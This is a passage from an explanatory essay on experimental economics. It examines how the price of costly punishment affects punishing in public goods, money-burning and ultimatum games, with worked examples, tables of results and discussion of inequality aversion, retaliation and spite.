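The price coefficient for the principled cooperators is −1.13, with a standard error of 0.90, which is not statistically significant. With only 22 people, this is weak evidence that price has no effect on them. The data are compatible with coefficients from about −2.9 to 0.6, a range that includes the −1.93 Carpenter estimated for everybody together. He also tested directly whether cooperators and hypocritical free riders respond differently to price, and the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

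The published elasticities, like the overall figure, also leave out the extra term for rising prices. This term is −0.99 for the cooperators, nearly as large as their main price effect, and 0.25 in the other direction for the hypocritical free riders. Including it gives both types an elasticity of about −0.9 in the rising sessions, so the difference between them comes entirely from the sessions in which the price fell. Neither type's extra term is statistically significant, so the data don't establish that the types are the same, but they give no better reason to conclude that the types differ.

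Even the published elasticities imply that cooperators paid attention to price. Players typed in the amount they wanted to spend, so someone who always typed the same amount would have an elasticity of −1, almost exactly the hypocritical free riders' −1.03. A cooperator with an elasticity of −0.34 must have spent more as the price rose, which kept the free rider's loss from shrinking as much as it otherwise would have. She seems to have had a fairly definite idea of how much a free rider should lose and to have checked the rate to achieve it. This is compatible with following a norm, but not with following it without regard to price.

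The strongest evidence that people respond to the price of punishment comes from the end of the sessions in which it rose. In the last three periods, when removing one token cost four, nobody punished anyone. If the sessions were equal in size, that was 108 consecutive decisions without a purchase. Some of the players must have been principled cooperators, since Carpenter estimated a separate price effect for them in those sessions. Each of them therefore had a cut-off price below four tokens under those conditions.

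There may have been little left to punish by then, because contributions had fallen a long way. The principled cooperators themselves contributed about 3.5 tokens less in the rising sessions than in the falling ones. Carpenter suggests that they used punishment to hold back free riding while punishment was cheap, then gave up and stopped contributing when it became too expensive. This may well be right, but giving up for that reason is still a response to price. The last periods also combine the highest price with the end of the game and the lowest contributions, so we can't tell how much of the collapse was due to price alone.

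Carpenter compares the punishers in his experiment to lobster fishermen in Maine, who risk heavy fines and prison to cut the trap lines of people who overfish, and have even blown up boats. The comparison shows that some people enforce norms at great personal risk, but not how they would respond if the risk grew, which is what an elasticity measures.

### Sorting people before the price changes

The labels are open to question because a "free rider" is anyone who contributed less than the average, which was only about 7.5 tokens. Someone who gave six tokens every time and punished those who gave nothing would count as a hypocrite.

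Most punishers seem to base their punishment on how far the target's contribution fell short of their own. Albrecht, Kube and Traxler (2018), in *Cooperation and Norm Enforcement*, asked 628 people how they would punish in 11 situations, only one of which was real, without telling them which. Of the 296 who punished low contributors, 270 followed this pattern.

Albrecht and colleagues also used a separate game without punishment to identify cooperators, asking how much each person would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others. They classed people who gave more when others gave more as conditional cooperators, and people who always gave nothing as free riders. Of the conditional cooperators, 55 per cent punished low contributors, compared with 32 per cent of the free riders. Carpenter's types come from a repeated game, where contributions and punishment influence each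 other, and when Albrecht and colleagues applied their method for sorting punishers to choices in a game of this kind, the types came out quite differently.

The price in that experiment never changed, so the results cannot show whether cooperators care less about cost. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018) ran a closer test in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*. They too sorted people into conditional cooperators and free riders in a game without punishment. Contributions in a game with punishment don't reliably reveal a person's type, because the threat of punishment can make a free rider contribute, and a cooperator who expects others to contribute little may contribute nothing. The 272 participants in their second study then played one round with punishment. Each randomly drew a price of one third or 1 after contributing, so the price could not affect the sorting or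 the contributions.

| | Price | Conditional cooperators | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average spent on punishing lower contributors | 1/3 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| | 1 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Average amount removed | 1/3 | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| | 1 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Share who punished | 1/3 | 60% | 71% |
| | 1 | 29% | 39% |

Conditional cooperators and free riders spent the same at the lower price. At the higher price both spent about half as much, and each unit spent did a third as much harm, so the amount removed fell by more than 80 per cent. The elasticity was about −1.7 for the conditional cooperators and −1.5 for the free riders. If anything, the cooperators were slightly more sensitive to price, but the gap between the types at the higher price could be due to chance. Both elasticities are beyond −1, the value that would result if people spent the same amount at either price.

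Part of this drop may not be a response to price itself. Punishing a free rider narrows the gap in earnings at a price of one third but not at a price of 1, so someone who punishes only to catch up would stop at the higher price. The comparison between conditional cooperators and free riders is safer, because both types faced the same two prices and lost the same opportunity to catch up. Weber and colleagues also found that both types were about equally angry at people who contributed less than they had.

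## Egas and Riedl, Nikiforakis and Normann: changing cost and impact separately

Weber and colleagues raised the price of punishment by making each token do less harm, while Anderson and Putterman raised it by charging more. People may respond differently to these two changes.

### One price, several sets of terms

Suppose a punishment point costs the punisher either 1 or 3 tokens and removes either 1 or 3 tokens from the target, which gives four sets of terms. Three hypothetical players face the same free rider. Anna removes 6 tokens when each token removed costs her one third of a token, 3 when it costs her 1, and none when it costs her 3. Ben removes 6 tokens whatever it costs him. Carl always assigns two points, regardless of the terms.

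| Cost of a point | Target's loss per point | Price | Anna removes | Ben removes | Carl removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.00 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

An experimenter who only weakens the points, going from the first row to the second, will conclude that Carl is the most price-sensitive of the three, with an elasticity of −1. An experimenter who only raises the charge, going from the first row to the third, will find that Carl's elasticity is zero, the same as Ben's. The price is 1 in both middle rows, and Anna and Ben each remove the same amount in both, but Carl removes three times as much when points are stronger.

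If punishment depends only on the price, tripling both the cost and the loss should leave the harm unchanged. But points come in whole numbers. Someone who wants to take 2 tokens from a free rider can do so when a point removes 1, but has to choose between 0 and 3 when a point removes 3.

### How much free riding goes unpunished

Egas and Riedl (2008), in *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation*, varied both the cost to the punisher and the loss to the target. They ran the experiment over the internet, which let them recruit a large and varied group, while most researchers in this field rely on students. They conclude that punishment depends strongly on the ratio of cost to impact, so most of their participants probably responded to that ratio.

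People punished at every ratio of cost to impact that Egas and Riedl tried. But the less harm a punishment token did relative to its cost, the more someone had to free ride before anybody punished them. Egas and Riedl argue that this threshold alone determines how punishment affects cooperation.

Casari and Luini's idea of punishment as a taste shows how such a threshold could arise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a punisher would give up 0.1 tokens to remove a first token from somebody for every token that person contributed below the group average. At a price of one third, the punisher acts only if the shortfall is more than about 3 tokens. The shortfall has to be more than 10 tokens at a price of 1 and more than 30 at a price of 3, which is impossible if each player has only 20 tokens to contribute.

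The threshold is the counterpart of the cut-off price: it is the mildest offence that still draws punishment at a given price.

The threshold also helps explain why expensive punishment fails to sustain cooperation. With a threshold of 10 tokens, a player who cares only about money can contribute 9 tokens less than the others without losing anything. If several players do this, the average drops, and in the next period it is safe to contribute even less. With a threshold of 3 tokens, contributions have much less room to fall. Egas and Riedl found that cooperation lasted only when punishing cost the punisher little and hurt the target a lot.

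Egas and Riedl describe the decision to punish as an "amalgam" of emotional response and cost-benefit analysis. This falls between the two accounts of punishment that Anderson and Putterman set out, blind anger and a taste with a price. The results count against blind anger, because people who ignored the cost would punish offences just as mild when the price was higher. It is less clear that explaining the rest requires emotion and calculation as separate ingredients, since a taste for hurting free riders that grows with the offence would produce both the downward slope and the threshold.

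### Changing only the harm

Nikiforakis and Normann kept the cost of a punishment point at one token and varied only the target's loss, from one token to four. The price therefore ranged from 1 to 0.25. These figures come from their 2005 draft and may differ from those in the 2008 published version.

Nikiforakis and Normann recruited 120 people at two colleges of the University of London and put them in groups of four that stayed together for ten periods. Each player received 20 tokens a period and earned 0.4 tokens from every token in the common project. Six groups played at each price, and six more played without punishment. Players saw what the others had contributed but never learned who had punished them. The computer renumbered group members every period, so nobody could follow one person's behaviour over time.

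Each row of the table covers 24 people over ten periods.

| Target's loss per token spent | Price | Tokens spent on punishing | Tokens removed from targets | Average contribution (out of 20) | Tokens removed per token not contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 300 | 300 | 8.05 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 256 | 512 | 11.83 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 202 | 606 | 15.87 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 102 | 408 | 17.03 | 0.57 |

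Carl would have bought the same number of points in every row. These players bought fewer as each point did more harm, so they paid attention to what the target lost. The harm they did doubled as the price fell from 1 to one third, an elasticity of about −0.64. When the price fell again to a quarter, the harm dropped by a third, which at face value means the last price cut made people punish less.

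A better explanation is that they had less to punish. Groups without punishment contributed 4.69 tokens on average, and contributions rose with every increase in the harm a token could do. In the last two periods, players contributed everything in 75 per cent of decisions at the lowest price, compared with 15 per cent at a price of 1. The last column of the table roughly adjusts for this by dividing the harm by the number of tokens that players kept for themselves. On this measure, the drop at the lowest price nearly disappears, and players punished almost six times as hard at a price of one third as at a price of 1.

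That column overcorrects, though. People mostly punish members who contribute less than the others, and in a group where everybody contributes almost nothing, each member keeps a lot of tokens but nobody contributes much less than the rest. Nikiforakis and Normann fitted a regression that controls for the gap between the target's contribution and the average of the other members, as well as the punisher's income, the group's average contribution and the period. With these controls, players removed 0.64 tokens more per decision at a price of one third than at a price of 1. They removed 0.42 tokens per decision at a price of 1, which implies an elasticity of about −0.85. Punishment still fell by 0.13 tokens when the price dropped further, from one third to one quarter.

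The regression is an ordinary one rather than a tobit, so it probably understates how sensitive people are to price. Also, according to the draft's text, there was less punishment in groups with high average contributions, but the coefficient for that control in the table is positive.

Even so, −0.85 is the same elasticity that Anderson and Putterman's model implies for a modest offence, and it is close to Carpenter's −0.79. Anderson and Putterman changed the cost of punishing, while Nikiforakis and Normann changed the harm it did, so cost and harm seem to matter about equally. Nikiforakis and Normann report that players also punished less often at the higher price in a 1992 study of a shared resource by Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, which used prices of one half and one quarter.

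The estimates from Weber and colleagues are harder to reconcile. They also raised the price from one third to 1 by weakening the punishment, but their elasticities were −1.5 and −1.7, so whether cost or impact changed can't explain the difference. However, their participants played only one round with punishment, while Nikiforakis and Normann's had up to nine more periods with the people they punished.

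### Punishing as an investment

Nikiforakis and Normann chose fixed groups because earlier experiments had found more punishment in them, and they expected a clearer effect on contributions. Fixed groups suit that purpose, but they also give a player who cares only about money a reason to punish.

In their game, someone who keeps all 20 tokens gains 12 by doing so, since contributing them would have returned only 8. A punisher who removes 12 tokens from her cancels the gain. If she then contributes everything for the rest of the game, each of the others earns 8 tokens more in every remaining period. A lone punisher pays 12 times the price and gets back 8 tokens for each period left, so punishing her is profitable when

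price < (8 ÷ 12) × periods left.

In the first period, with nine still to come, this player would pay any price up to 6. The limit falls to 1.33 with two periods still to come, 0.67 with one, and zero in the last period.

A player who reasons this way removes 12 tokens at every price below his limit, because a smaller punishment would leave free riding profitable and a larger one would add nothing. Above the limit he removes none. All four of Nikiforakis and Normann's prices are below his limit until the last two periods, so his demand curve would look flat for most of the game even though he is calculating throughout.

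Players like this would make the average demand curve flatter, which may be why Nikiforakis and Normann's estimate is smaller than those of Weber and colleagues, though no experiment has compared the two designs with everything else equal. The calculation also assumes that punished free riders reform. Under standard theory they would not, because nobody would punish in the last period, so a threat to do so is empty, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. But a player only needs to hope for reform to find punishment an attractive investment.

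The last period removes this motive in a fixed group, as stranger matching does throughout, and Nikiforakis and Normann report who punished then.

| Price | People who punished in the last period (out of 24) |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 3 |
| 0.33 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 9 |

The total is 19 of 96, or 20 per cent, although the draft gives it as about 16 per cent. By this period contributions had dropped and punishing could no longer pay, yet at every price except 1, players punished more than in any other period of the second half. Some players therefore punished for its own sake, and more did so when it was cheap. The counts are small and members of a group influence each other, so the results cannot support an elasticity estimate, but they point in the same direction as the stranger experiments.

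At a price of 1, by contrast, players largely gave up punishing. They removed 230 tokens in the first five periods and 70 in the last five, while contributions kept falling. But two of the six groups contributed more than 14 tokens on average, while three contributed fewer than 4, so punishment at this price can sustain cooperation in a group that starts well.

The time that players spend together may also explain a disagreement about whether punishment makes people richer. Egas and Riedl found that earnings were lowest where punishment sustained cooperation, because players destroyed more than they gained from the extra contributions. But in Nikiforakis and Normann, players earned 28.1 tokens a period when punishment had a price of a quarter, compared with 22.8 without punishment and 22.3 at a price of 1. Even at the lowest price, players' total earnings didn't overtake those of the groups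 without punishment until the fourth period, and at a price of one third, not until the seventh. After a few periods of high contributions, players rarely needed to punish, so punishment cost them almost nothing.

### Fifty tokens of harm for one

In Nikiforakis and Normann's experiment, the cheapest punishment removed four tokens for each token spent. In 2012, 96 students at Chapman University in California played a similar game in which each token spent removed 50, a price of 0.02 per token removed. They played six rounds in groups of four and never met the same person twice. Each had 20 tokens a round to contribute and could buy up to ten units of punishment against each of the other three.

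Even a free rider among three full contributors earned only 44 tokens in a round, so a single unit of punishment took away more than a round's earnings. The experimenter gave each participant 1,500 or 2,000 tokens at the start to cover such losses. A token was worth one US cent.

Contributions averaged 14 tokens in the first round and more than 19 in the last two. Players received between 1.5 and 3 units of punishment per round on average, out of a possible 30, and in 71.5 per cent of decisions they bought none.

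The count of units is misleading for the same reason that Carl's two points were. Each unit removed 50 tokens, so the average player at Chapman lost between 74 and 150 tokens a round, worth $0.74 to $1.50. Nikiforakis and Normann's players in London lost about 2.5 tokens per period at a price of one third, and at about 7.5 US cents per token this was worth about 19 cents. The harm at Chapman was four to eight times as great at a price 17 times lower, which gives an elasticity between about −0.5 and −0.7. This estimate is rough because the two experiments differed in their participants, how players were matched and how much money they had available. But it fits the pattern in Anderson and Putterman's data, where demand was inelastic at low prices.

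Students at Chapman lost an average of 460 tokens over the six rounds, not counting the sum they started with. Each would have gained 120 if nobody had contributed or punished. Extremely cheap punishment produced nearly full cooperation, but it left almost everyone worse off than if they had all been selfish.

The proportion of people who punish seems to respond to price quite differently from the amount of harm they do. In Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment, where each token spent on punishment removed three from the person punished, people bought no punishment in 70.6 per cent of decisions, almost the same as at Chapman. But among Weber and colleagues' conditional cooperators, the share who punished roughly halved as the price rose from one third to 1. Below a certain price, making punishment cheaper may not attract new punishers, because the people who still don't punish object to it or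 have nobody they want to punish.

The size of the unit may also explain why students at Chapman held back. A student who wanted to take 5 tokens from a slightly stingy player had to take 50 or nothing, and some may have chosen nothing, despite the low price, because 50 seemed too harsh. If the experimenter had sold fractions of a unit at the same rate, more students might have punished, and each might have done less harm. Without such a test, we can't tell how much of the restraint came from students who didn't want to punish at all and how much from students who didn't want to punish that hard.

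When punishment was cheap, students also punished people who had done nothing wrong. In the first round, students who contributed 10 tokens or fewer lost about 123 tokens to punishment on average, but those who contributed all 20 still lost about 26, most of what they could earn in a round. The average loss was highest, at 150 tokens, in the sixth round, when hardly anybody contributed less than half. By then the students knew how much others had taken from them, and some may have punished members of their new groups in response.

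One of the four sessions accounted for a large part of the late punishment, averaging 4.8 units per player per round, while students in another finished only slightly below 120 tokens. Students in two sessions had already played a different game with punishment. With only four sessions, the average harm at a price of 0.02 is therefore uncertain. The drop in earnings may partly reflect the game's short length, since players had only six rounds in which high contributions could make up for the early losses.

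## Punishment that cannot narrow the earnings gap

When the price of punishment is below 1, punishing a free rider both hurts her and narrows the earnings gap between her and the punisher, so it is hard to tell which effect the punisher wants. At a price of 1 or more, punishment cannot narrow the gap, so experiments at these prices can test the theory of inequality aversion.

### A dislike of falling behind

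Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), write this theory as a formula. In a group of n players, a person's satisfaction is

U = x − a × (sum of the others' leads over her) ÷ (n − 1) − b × (sum of her leads over the others) ÷ (n − 1),

where x is what she earns herself. The weight a measures how much she minds being behind, and b how much she minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that b is no larger than a and lies between 0 and 1. Somebody with a b of 1 would throw away a dollar just to cut her lead by a dollar, which they find implausible. They put no upper limit on a.

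Take two players, one of whom is behind. If she removes one token from the other at a price of p, she loses p and the gap shrinks by 1 − p. Her satisfaction changes by

−p + a(1 − p),

which is positive when p < a/(1 + a). With a = 1 she punishes at any price below 0.5, and with a = 4 at any price below 0.8. However much she minds being behind, her threshold stays below 1.

For example, suppose she has 24 tokens, the other player has 44, and a = 1. Her satisfaction is 24 − 20 = 4. Removing one of the other player's tokens at a price of 0.4 leaves her with 23.6 and a gap of 19.4, so her satisfaction rises to 4.2. At a price of 0.6, she has 23.4 and a gap of 19.6, so her satisfaction falls to 3.8.

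Now add a third player, who earned the same as the punisher and does not punish. Each token she removes still narrows the gap with the richer player by 1 − p, but it also puts her p behind the third player. With two other players, each gap counts for half:

−p + (a/2)(1 − p) − (a/2)p.

This is positive when p < a/(2(1 + a)), so the threshold is 0.25 for a = 1 and 0.4 for a = 4, half of what each was without the added bystander.

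The cut-off price rises again if the third player also punishes. Suppose the two poorer players split the punishment needed to equalize all three players' earnings. If one of them did less than her share, she would earn more than her partner and less than the richer player, and she would dislike both gaps. If b is 0.5, Fehr and Schmidt's formula implies that she does her share at prices up to 0.40 when a = 1 and up to 0.73 when a = 4. In this theory, a person's cut-off price depends on what she expects the others to do.

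A weight of 4 is high. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that a tenth of people have it, because some people in bargaining experiments reject offers very close to an equal split. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combines 289 estimates of sensitivity to inequality from 40 articles and finds a mean weight of 0.467. Someone with that weight would stop punishing once the price reached 0.32 with one other player, or 0.16 in a group of three if she had to punish alone.

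### All-or-nothing curves

In this theory, each token removed is worth as much to the punisher as the last until the gap has closed. If the price is below her threshold, she therefore keeps buying until she has caught up, and if it is above, she buys nothing. Below the threshold, her purchases grow as the price rises, because at price p each token removed narrows the gap by only 1 − p, so closing a gap of 10 takes 10 ÷ (1 − p) tokens. That is about 13 tokens at a price of 0.25 and 25 at a price of 0.60.

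A group of such people can still produce a smooth, falling demand curve. For example, if five people with weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 4 each face one richer player who is 10 tokens ahead, their thresholds are 0, 0.20, 0.33, 0.50 and 0.80.

| Price | People who punish | Tokens each of them removes | Average over all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4 | 11.1 | 8.9 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 13.3 | 8.0 |
| 0.40 | 2 | 16.7 | 6.7 |
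| 0.60 | 1 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | – | 0 |

Between prices of 0.10 and 0.60, the average amount removed falls with an elasticity of about −0.3 because some people stop punishing, even though everyone who continues removes more than before. To detect both changes, researchers need to observe the same person at several prices, or at least separate the share of people who punish from the amount each punisher removes.

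The sharp cut-off comes from assuming that people mind every token of a gap equally, a simplification that Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge may not be fully realistic. If a person minded each token less as the gap shrank, she would stop punishing before closing it. She would stop sooner at higher prices, so her punishment would fall smoothly. She would still stop punishing altogether at some price below 1, because punishment at a price of 1 does not narrow the gap.

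### Punishing one for one

Falk and colleagues tested this prediction with 213 students in Zurich, who played a single round in groups of three. Each player either cooperated or defected. If all three cooperated, each earned 36 tokens, and if all defected, each earned 20. A lone defector earned 44, while the two cooperators earned 24 each. Each player could then remove up to 25 tokens from each of the others.

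In the cheap version, which 120 students played, each token spent on punishment removed 2.5 tokens from a defector or 3⅓ from a cooperator, so removing one token cost 0.4 or 0.3 tokens. In the expensive version, which the other 93 played, each token spent removed one token from either, so the price was 1. Students said how much they would remove in each possible case before they learned what the others had done. These figures come from the June 2005 discussion paper, and Falk and colleagues published the study in *Econometrica* that November.

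| Who punished whom | Cheap version | One-for-one version |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators punishing defectors | 68.5% (50 of 73) | 59.6% (28 of 47) |
| Cooperators punishing cooperators | 6.8% | 0% |
| Defectors punishing defectors | 40.4% (19 of 47) | 2.2% (1 of 46) |
| Defectors punishing cooperators | 34.0% (16 of 47) | 0% |

Inequality aversion predicts zeros throughout the right-hand column. Yet about six in ten cooperators paid to punish defectors, although doing so could not bring them level with the defectors and would put them behind any cooperator who did not pay. Those who punished removed nearly as much as punishers in the cheap version, an average of 8.0 tokens against 8.3, so they spent about two and a half times as much.

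Even the cheap version gives the theory some trouble, but it cannot rule the theory out because nobody knows what the students expected of one another. More than two thirds of cooperators punished at a price of 0.4. A cooperator who expected to punish alone would need a value of *a* above 4 to do so, but if she expected the other cooperator to do his share, a value just above 1 would be enough (again with *b* at 0.5).

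Results from Falk and colleagues count against a rival theory, by the economists Bolton and Ockenfels, in which people compare their earnings only with the group's average or total. Such a person doesn't care who loses the money, so she should choose the cheapest target. To test this, Falk and colleagues made cooperators cheaper to punish than defectors. Of the 73 cooperators, 45 punished only defectors, 5 punished both, and none punished only cooperators.

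Falk and colleagues conclude that the main motive is retaliation, a wish to harm someone who has acted unfairly, whatever the effect on the earnings gap. Other findings are consistent with this. Anderson and Putterman's participants sometimes punished even when removing a dollar cost them 120 cents, and Weber and colleagues' participants sometimes did so at a price of 1. Some people also reject unfair offers when doing so harms only themselves.

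The case for retaliation rests on ruling out other motives. The students singled out defectors even though they could not gain from punishing or narrow the earnings gap, so a wish to hurt wrongdoers is the obvious remaining explanation. However, a student who thought defectors ought to lose about 8 tokens, but had no desire to see them suffer, would have made the same choices.

### A nearly flat curve, between two prices

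Multiplying the share who punished by the average amount removed gives about 5.7 tokens per cooperator in the cheap version and 4.8 in the more expensive one. The elasticity is therefore about −0.2, so punishment responded far less to price than in most estimates from public goods games. When Weber and colleagues raised the price from one third to 1, the harm done by conditional cooperators fell by more than 80 per cent.

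The size of the offence may explain part of the difference. In Zurich a player could only cooperate or defect, so every offence was as large as the game allowed. Weber and colleagues' figures cover punishment of anyone who contributed less than the punisher, even slightly less. Egas and Riedl's threshold implies that such mild offences are the first to go unpunished as the price rises.

The cooperators in the two versions may also have differed. Students read about the punishment stage before choosing whether to cooperate, and 61 per cent cooperated when punishment was cheap, against 51 per cent when it was expensive. That difference could be chance. But if less committed cooperators defected when punishment was expensive, those who remained were more determined punishers, and the curve looks flatter than it is.

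The amount someone names in advance may also differ from what he would remove when facing a real defector. Falk and colleagues repeated the version with cheap punishment with 102 other students, who responded to actual choices. About the same share of cooperators punished defectors, but they punished almost twice as severely. Nobody ran this check at a price of 1, so it is unclear whether students responding to actual choices would have been more or less sensitive to the price.

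Because the experiment used only two prices, it also cannot show the highest price each person would pay to punish. For the 28 cooperators who punished at a price of 1, that cut-off was at least 1, and it may have been quite ordinary. In Carpenter's rising-price sessions, nobody punished at a price of 4.

### Why defectors stopped

In the cheap version, a third or more of defectors also paid to punish, and they punished fellow defectors and cooperators about equally. No reasonable idea of fairness explains this, since they had just taken advantage of the others. Falk and colleagues call it spite, which in its general form means wanting others to have less however they behaved. At a price of 0.3 or 0.4, punishing also put a defector further ahead of the target, or ahead of someone who had earned the same. At a price of 1 it left the gap unchanged, and only one defector in 46 punished. Falk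 and colleagues infer that defectors punished to increase their lead.

That inference is weaker than the one about cooperators. Moving from the cheap version to the expensive one changed both the price and the effect on the earnings gap. Cooperators kept punishing despite both changes, so neither a wish to catch up nor a low price can explain their punishment. The defectors stopped, and either change could have been the reason. By defecting, they had already shown some interest in money, and they may have found one token per token removed too expensive. A price of 0.9 would help separate the two explanations, because punishing would still slightly increase a defector's lead but would cost nearly as much as it does at 1.

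Another reason for doubt is that many of the people Weber and colleagues classed as free riders still punished at a price of 1, although some of them had probably contributed in the game itself.

### Destroying money that nobody took unfairly

In all these games the target may have done something to deserve punishment. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, removed that possibility. In 1998 they recruited 116 people at Warwick University, mostly students, and put them in groups of four. Over ten rounds each player could bet money with a one-in-three chance of winning twice the stake. Two players in each group, chosen by the alphabetical order of their surnames, received 130 "doblons" (worth 0.6 pence each) a round instead of 100, and then a gift of 500. After the betting, the favoured players had about £11 on average and the others about £6.

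Each player could then pay once, anonymously, to destroy the others' money, which Zizzo and Oswald call burning. Players could not profit from burning, and none of them had cheated or free ridden. Destroying one doblon cost 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 or 0.25 doblons, depending on the session.

Burning destroyed 48.7 per cent of the average player's earnings, and 62.5 per cent of participants burned something. Misunderstanding probably does not explain much of this. In about half the sessions, the experimenters explained aloud that burning could not earn anyone money. Among participants whose questionnaires suggested they had understood the game, slightly fewer burned in those sessions than in the others, but the amount destroyed was higher.

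The average player burned 525 doblons at a price of 0.25, which Zizzo and Oswald had expected to almost end burning, compared with an average of 940 across the three lower prices. The amount hardly changed between 0.02 and 0.10. Their paper reports inconsistent elasticities. The introduction gives a range of −0.07 to −0.9, but the results section gives about zero up to 0.10, −0.46 at 0.10 and −1.15 at 0.25. If people burned about 940 doblons at 0.10, the elasticity between 0.10 and 0.25 is roughly −0.6. Demand at low prices was even flatter than in Anderson and Putterman's experiment, although the targets in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment had broken no norm.

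The design may partly explain why burning changed so little with price. No player's balance could fall below zero, so a player who expected the others to burn all her money could burn theirs for free, whatever the official price. More than a quarter of those who burned would have ended below zero without this rule. Zizzo and Oswald found that these people burned only slightly more or less than others, a difference that could be due to chance.

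The share of people who burned did not vary detectably with price, which is hard to reconcile with inequality aversion. In a group of four with two equally poor players, a poor player who expects nobody else to burn will do so only at prices below a/(3(1 + a)), where a measures her aversion to earning less than others. She needs an a above 0.43 to burn at a price of 0.10, and above 3 at 0.25. The theory therefore predicts that many people stop burning between those prices, unless they expect others to burn too. But with only about 30 people at each price, the 1998 sessions could easily have missed a drop of ten or fifteen percentage points.

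### Envy, desert and getting in first

Most people who burned other players' money burned at least as much from a richer player as from a poorer one. Either envy or a dislike of inequality would produce this pattern. But the poorer players also cared where the money had come from. In Zizzo and Oswald's regression, they burned about 1.02 doblons for each extra doblon the target had received as an undeserved favour, and 0.65 for each extra doblon she had won by betting. A simple comparison of earnings cannot explain this difference.

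People can therefore harm others out of a sense of unfairness, even others who have not violated a norm. The favoured players had done nothing wrong, but they had benefited from an arbitrary rule, and the other players punished them because they could not punish the experimenter. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) treats the effects of merit and luck on people's views of unequal earnings separately from reciprocity, the wish to repay good or bad treatment.

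The favoured players burned money too, but more of them seem to have acted in self-defence or revenge. One wrote in the questionnaire that he knew he would be "fried by the other players", so he burned their money first. The regression shows the opposite pattern for these players, who burned winnings more than gifts. Zizzo (2000), in *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory*, found a similar split in related experiments. Poorer players targeted money that others had received arbitrarily, while favoured players were at least as aggressive towards money that others had earned.

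Retaliating in advance makes sense only if players expect others to burn their money. *Fear the evil eye*, an Oxford working paper, reports an experiment in which every player made a decision but only one decision, picked at random, took effect. A player whose decision took effect could not have her money burned by anyone else, so she had nothing to retaliate against. Almost half the players still burned money, and they destroyed about 23 per cent of the others' earnings.

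That is less than the 48.7 per cent burned in the Warwick experiment, but there three people could burn each player's money, and each of them accounted for roughly 16 per cent. A single player acting alone seems to have destroyed more than that. Fear of the others therefore does not explain most of the burning. Some Warwick players may have held back because they expected somebody else to burn the money.

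Demand in the second experiment was again inelastic up to a price of about 0.22. All the prices at Warwick were far below 1, so a poorer player who burned a richer one's money always caught up a little. These experiments therefore don't show whether burners who could not catch up would mostly keep paying, like the cooperators in Zurich, or almost all stop, like the defectors there.

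## Rejected ultimatum offers: high stakes and rejections that harm only the rejecter

In the ultimatum game, the bargaining experiment in which researchers first saw costly punishment, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, often called the pie, and a responder accepts or rejects. If she accepts, both receive the proposed shares. If she rejects, neither receives anything, so she can't choose how much to destroy, as people could in Zizzo and Oswald's money-burning experiment. Proposers offer about 40 per cent of the pie on average, and responders often reject small offers. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knew this would offer almost nothing.

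A rejection can be read as a purchase of punishment. A responder who refuses 20 out of 100 gives up 20 and destroys the proposer's 80, so she pays 0.25 for each unit she destroys. In general,

price = offer ÷ (pie − offer).

| Offer | Pie | Cost of rejecting | Proposer's loss | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
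| 200 | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 0.25 |

### Cheap to punish and insulting

Responders reject low offers most often, and these are also the cheapest to reject, as the table shows. But low offers are also more provocative, so comparing rejection rates across offers doesn't isolate the effect of price. Fehr and Gächter's data on free riders had the same problem.

Dora and Emil are two invented responders in a game where the proposer divides 100. Dora rejects any offer below 25 as insulting, whatever that costs her. Emil resents every unequal split equally, but he rejects one only if the price, meaning what he gives up per unit taken from the proposer, is below 0.3. Both reject offers of 10 and 20 and accept 30, so an ordinary ultimatum game with those offers would not distinguish them. An experimenter could distinguish them by keeping the offer at 20 but having a rejection take only 20 from the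 proposer instead of all 80. The price would then be 1, so Dora would still reject the offer and Emil would accept it.

A bigger pie raises the sums of money but not the price of rejection, which is the same for an offer of 200 out of 1,000 as for 20 out of 100.

*The relative price of fairness* (Eckel and Grossman, 1996) studies price in a punishment game and compares how men and women behave. Most ultimatum game researchers have instead varied how much a responder can destroy, the amount being divided, or whether a rejection hurts the proposer at all.

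### Shrinking an offer instead of rejecting it

Suppose a proposer keeps 80 out of 100, and the responder thinks he deserves to lose 30. In the standard game she can only take all 80 from him or nothing. *What Do Bargainers' Preferences Look Like?* (Andreoni, Castillo and Petrie, 2003) removed this restriction with a "convex" ultimatum game, in which the responder can also shrink both payoffs in proportion. If she halves them, she receives 10 and the proposer 40. She pays 10 to take 40 from him, which is half the punishment of a full rejection at the same price per unit.

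About half of the participants cared only about their own money. The other half preferred fairness, and some preferred a smaller pie for both players to a larger, unequal one. Andreoni and colleagues also describe the participants' preferences as convex, which roughly means that people prefer compromises to extremes. Fehr and Schmidt's formula doesn't allow such compromises because it treats punishment as all or nothing.

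Andreoni, Castillo and Petrie's follow-up, *Revealing Preferences for Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining* (2005), estimated a utility function for responders from their choices in the convex game and used it to successfully predict behaviour in standard games. A responder who rejects an offer outright in the standard game can therefore have preferences that would have led her to punish only partially if the rules had allowed it. Rejecting every offer below some threshold does not show that she follows a rigid rule, since she may be doing so only because the game offers no partial punishment.

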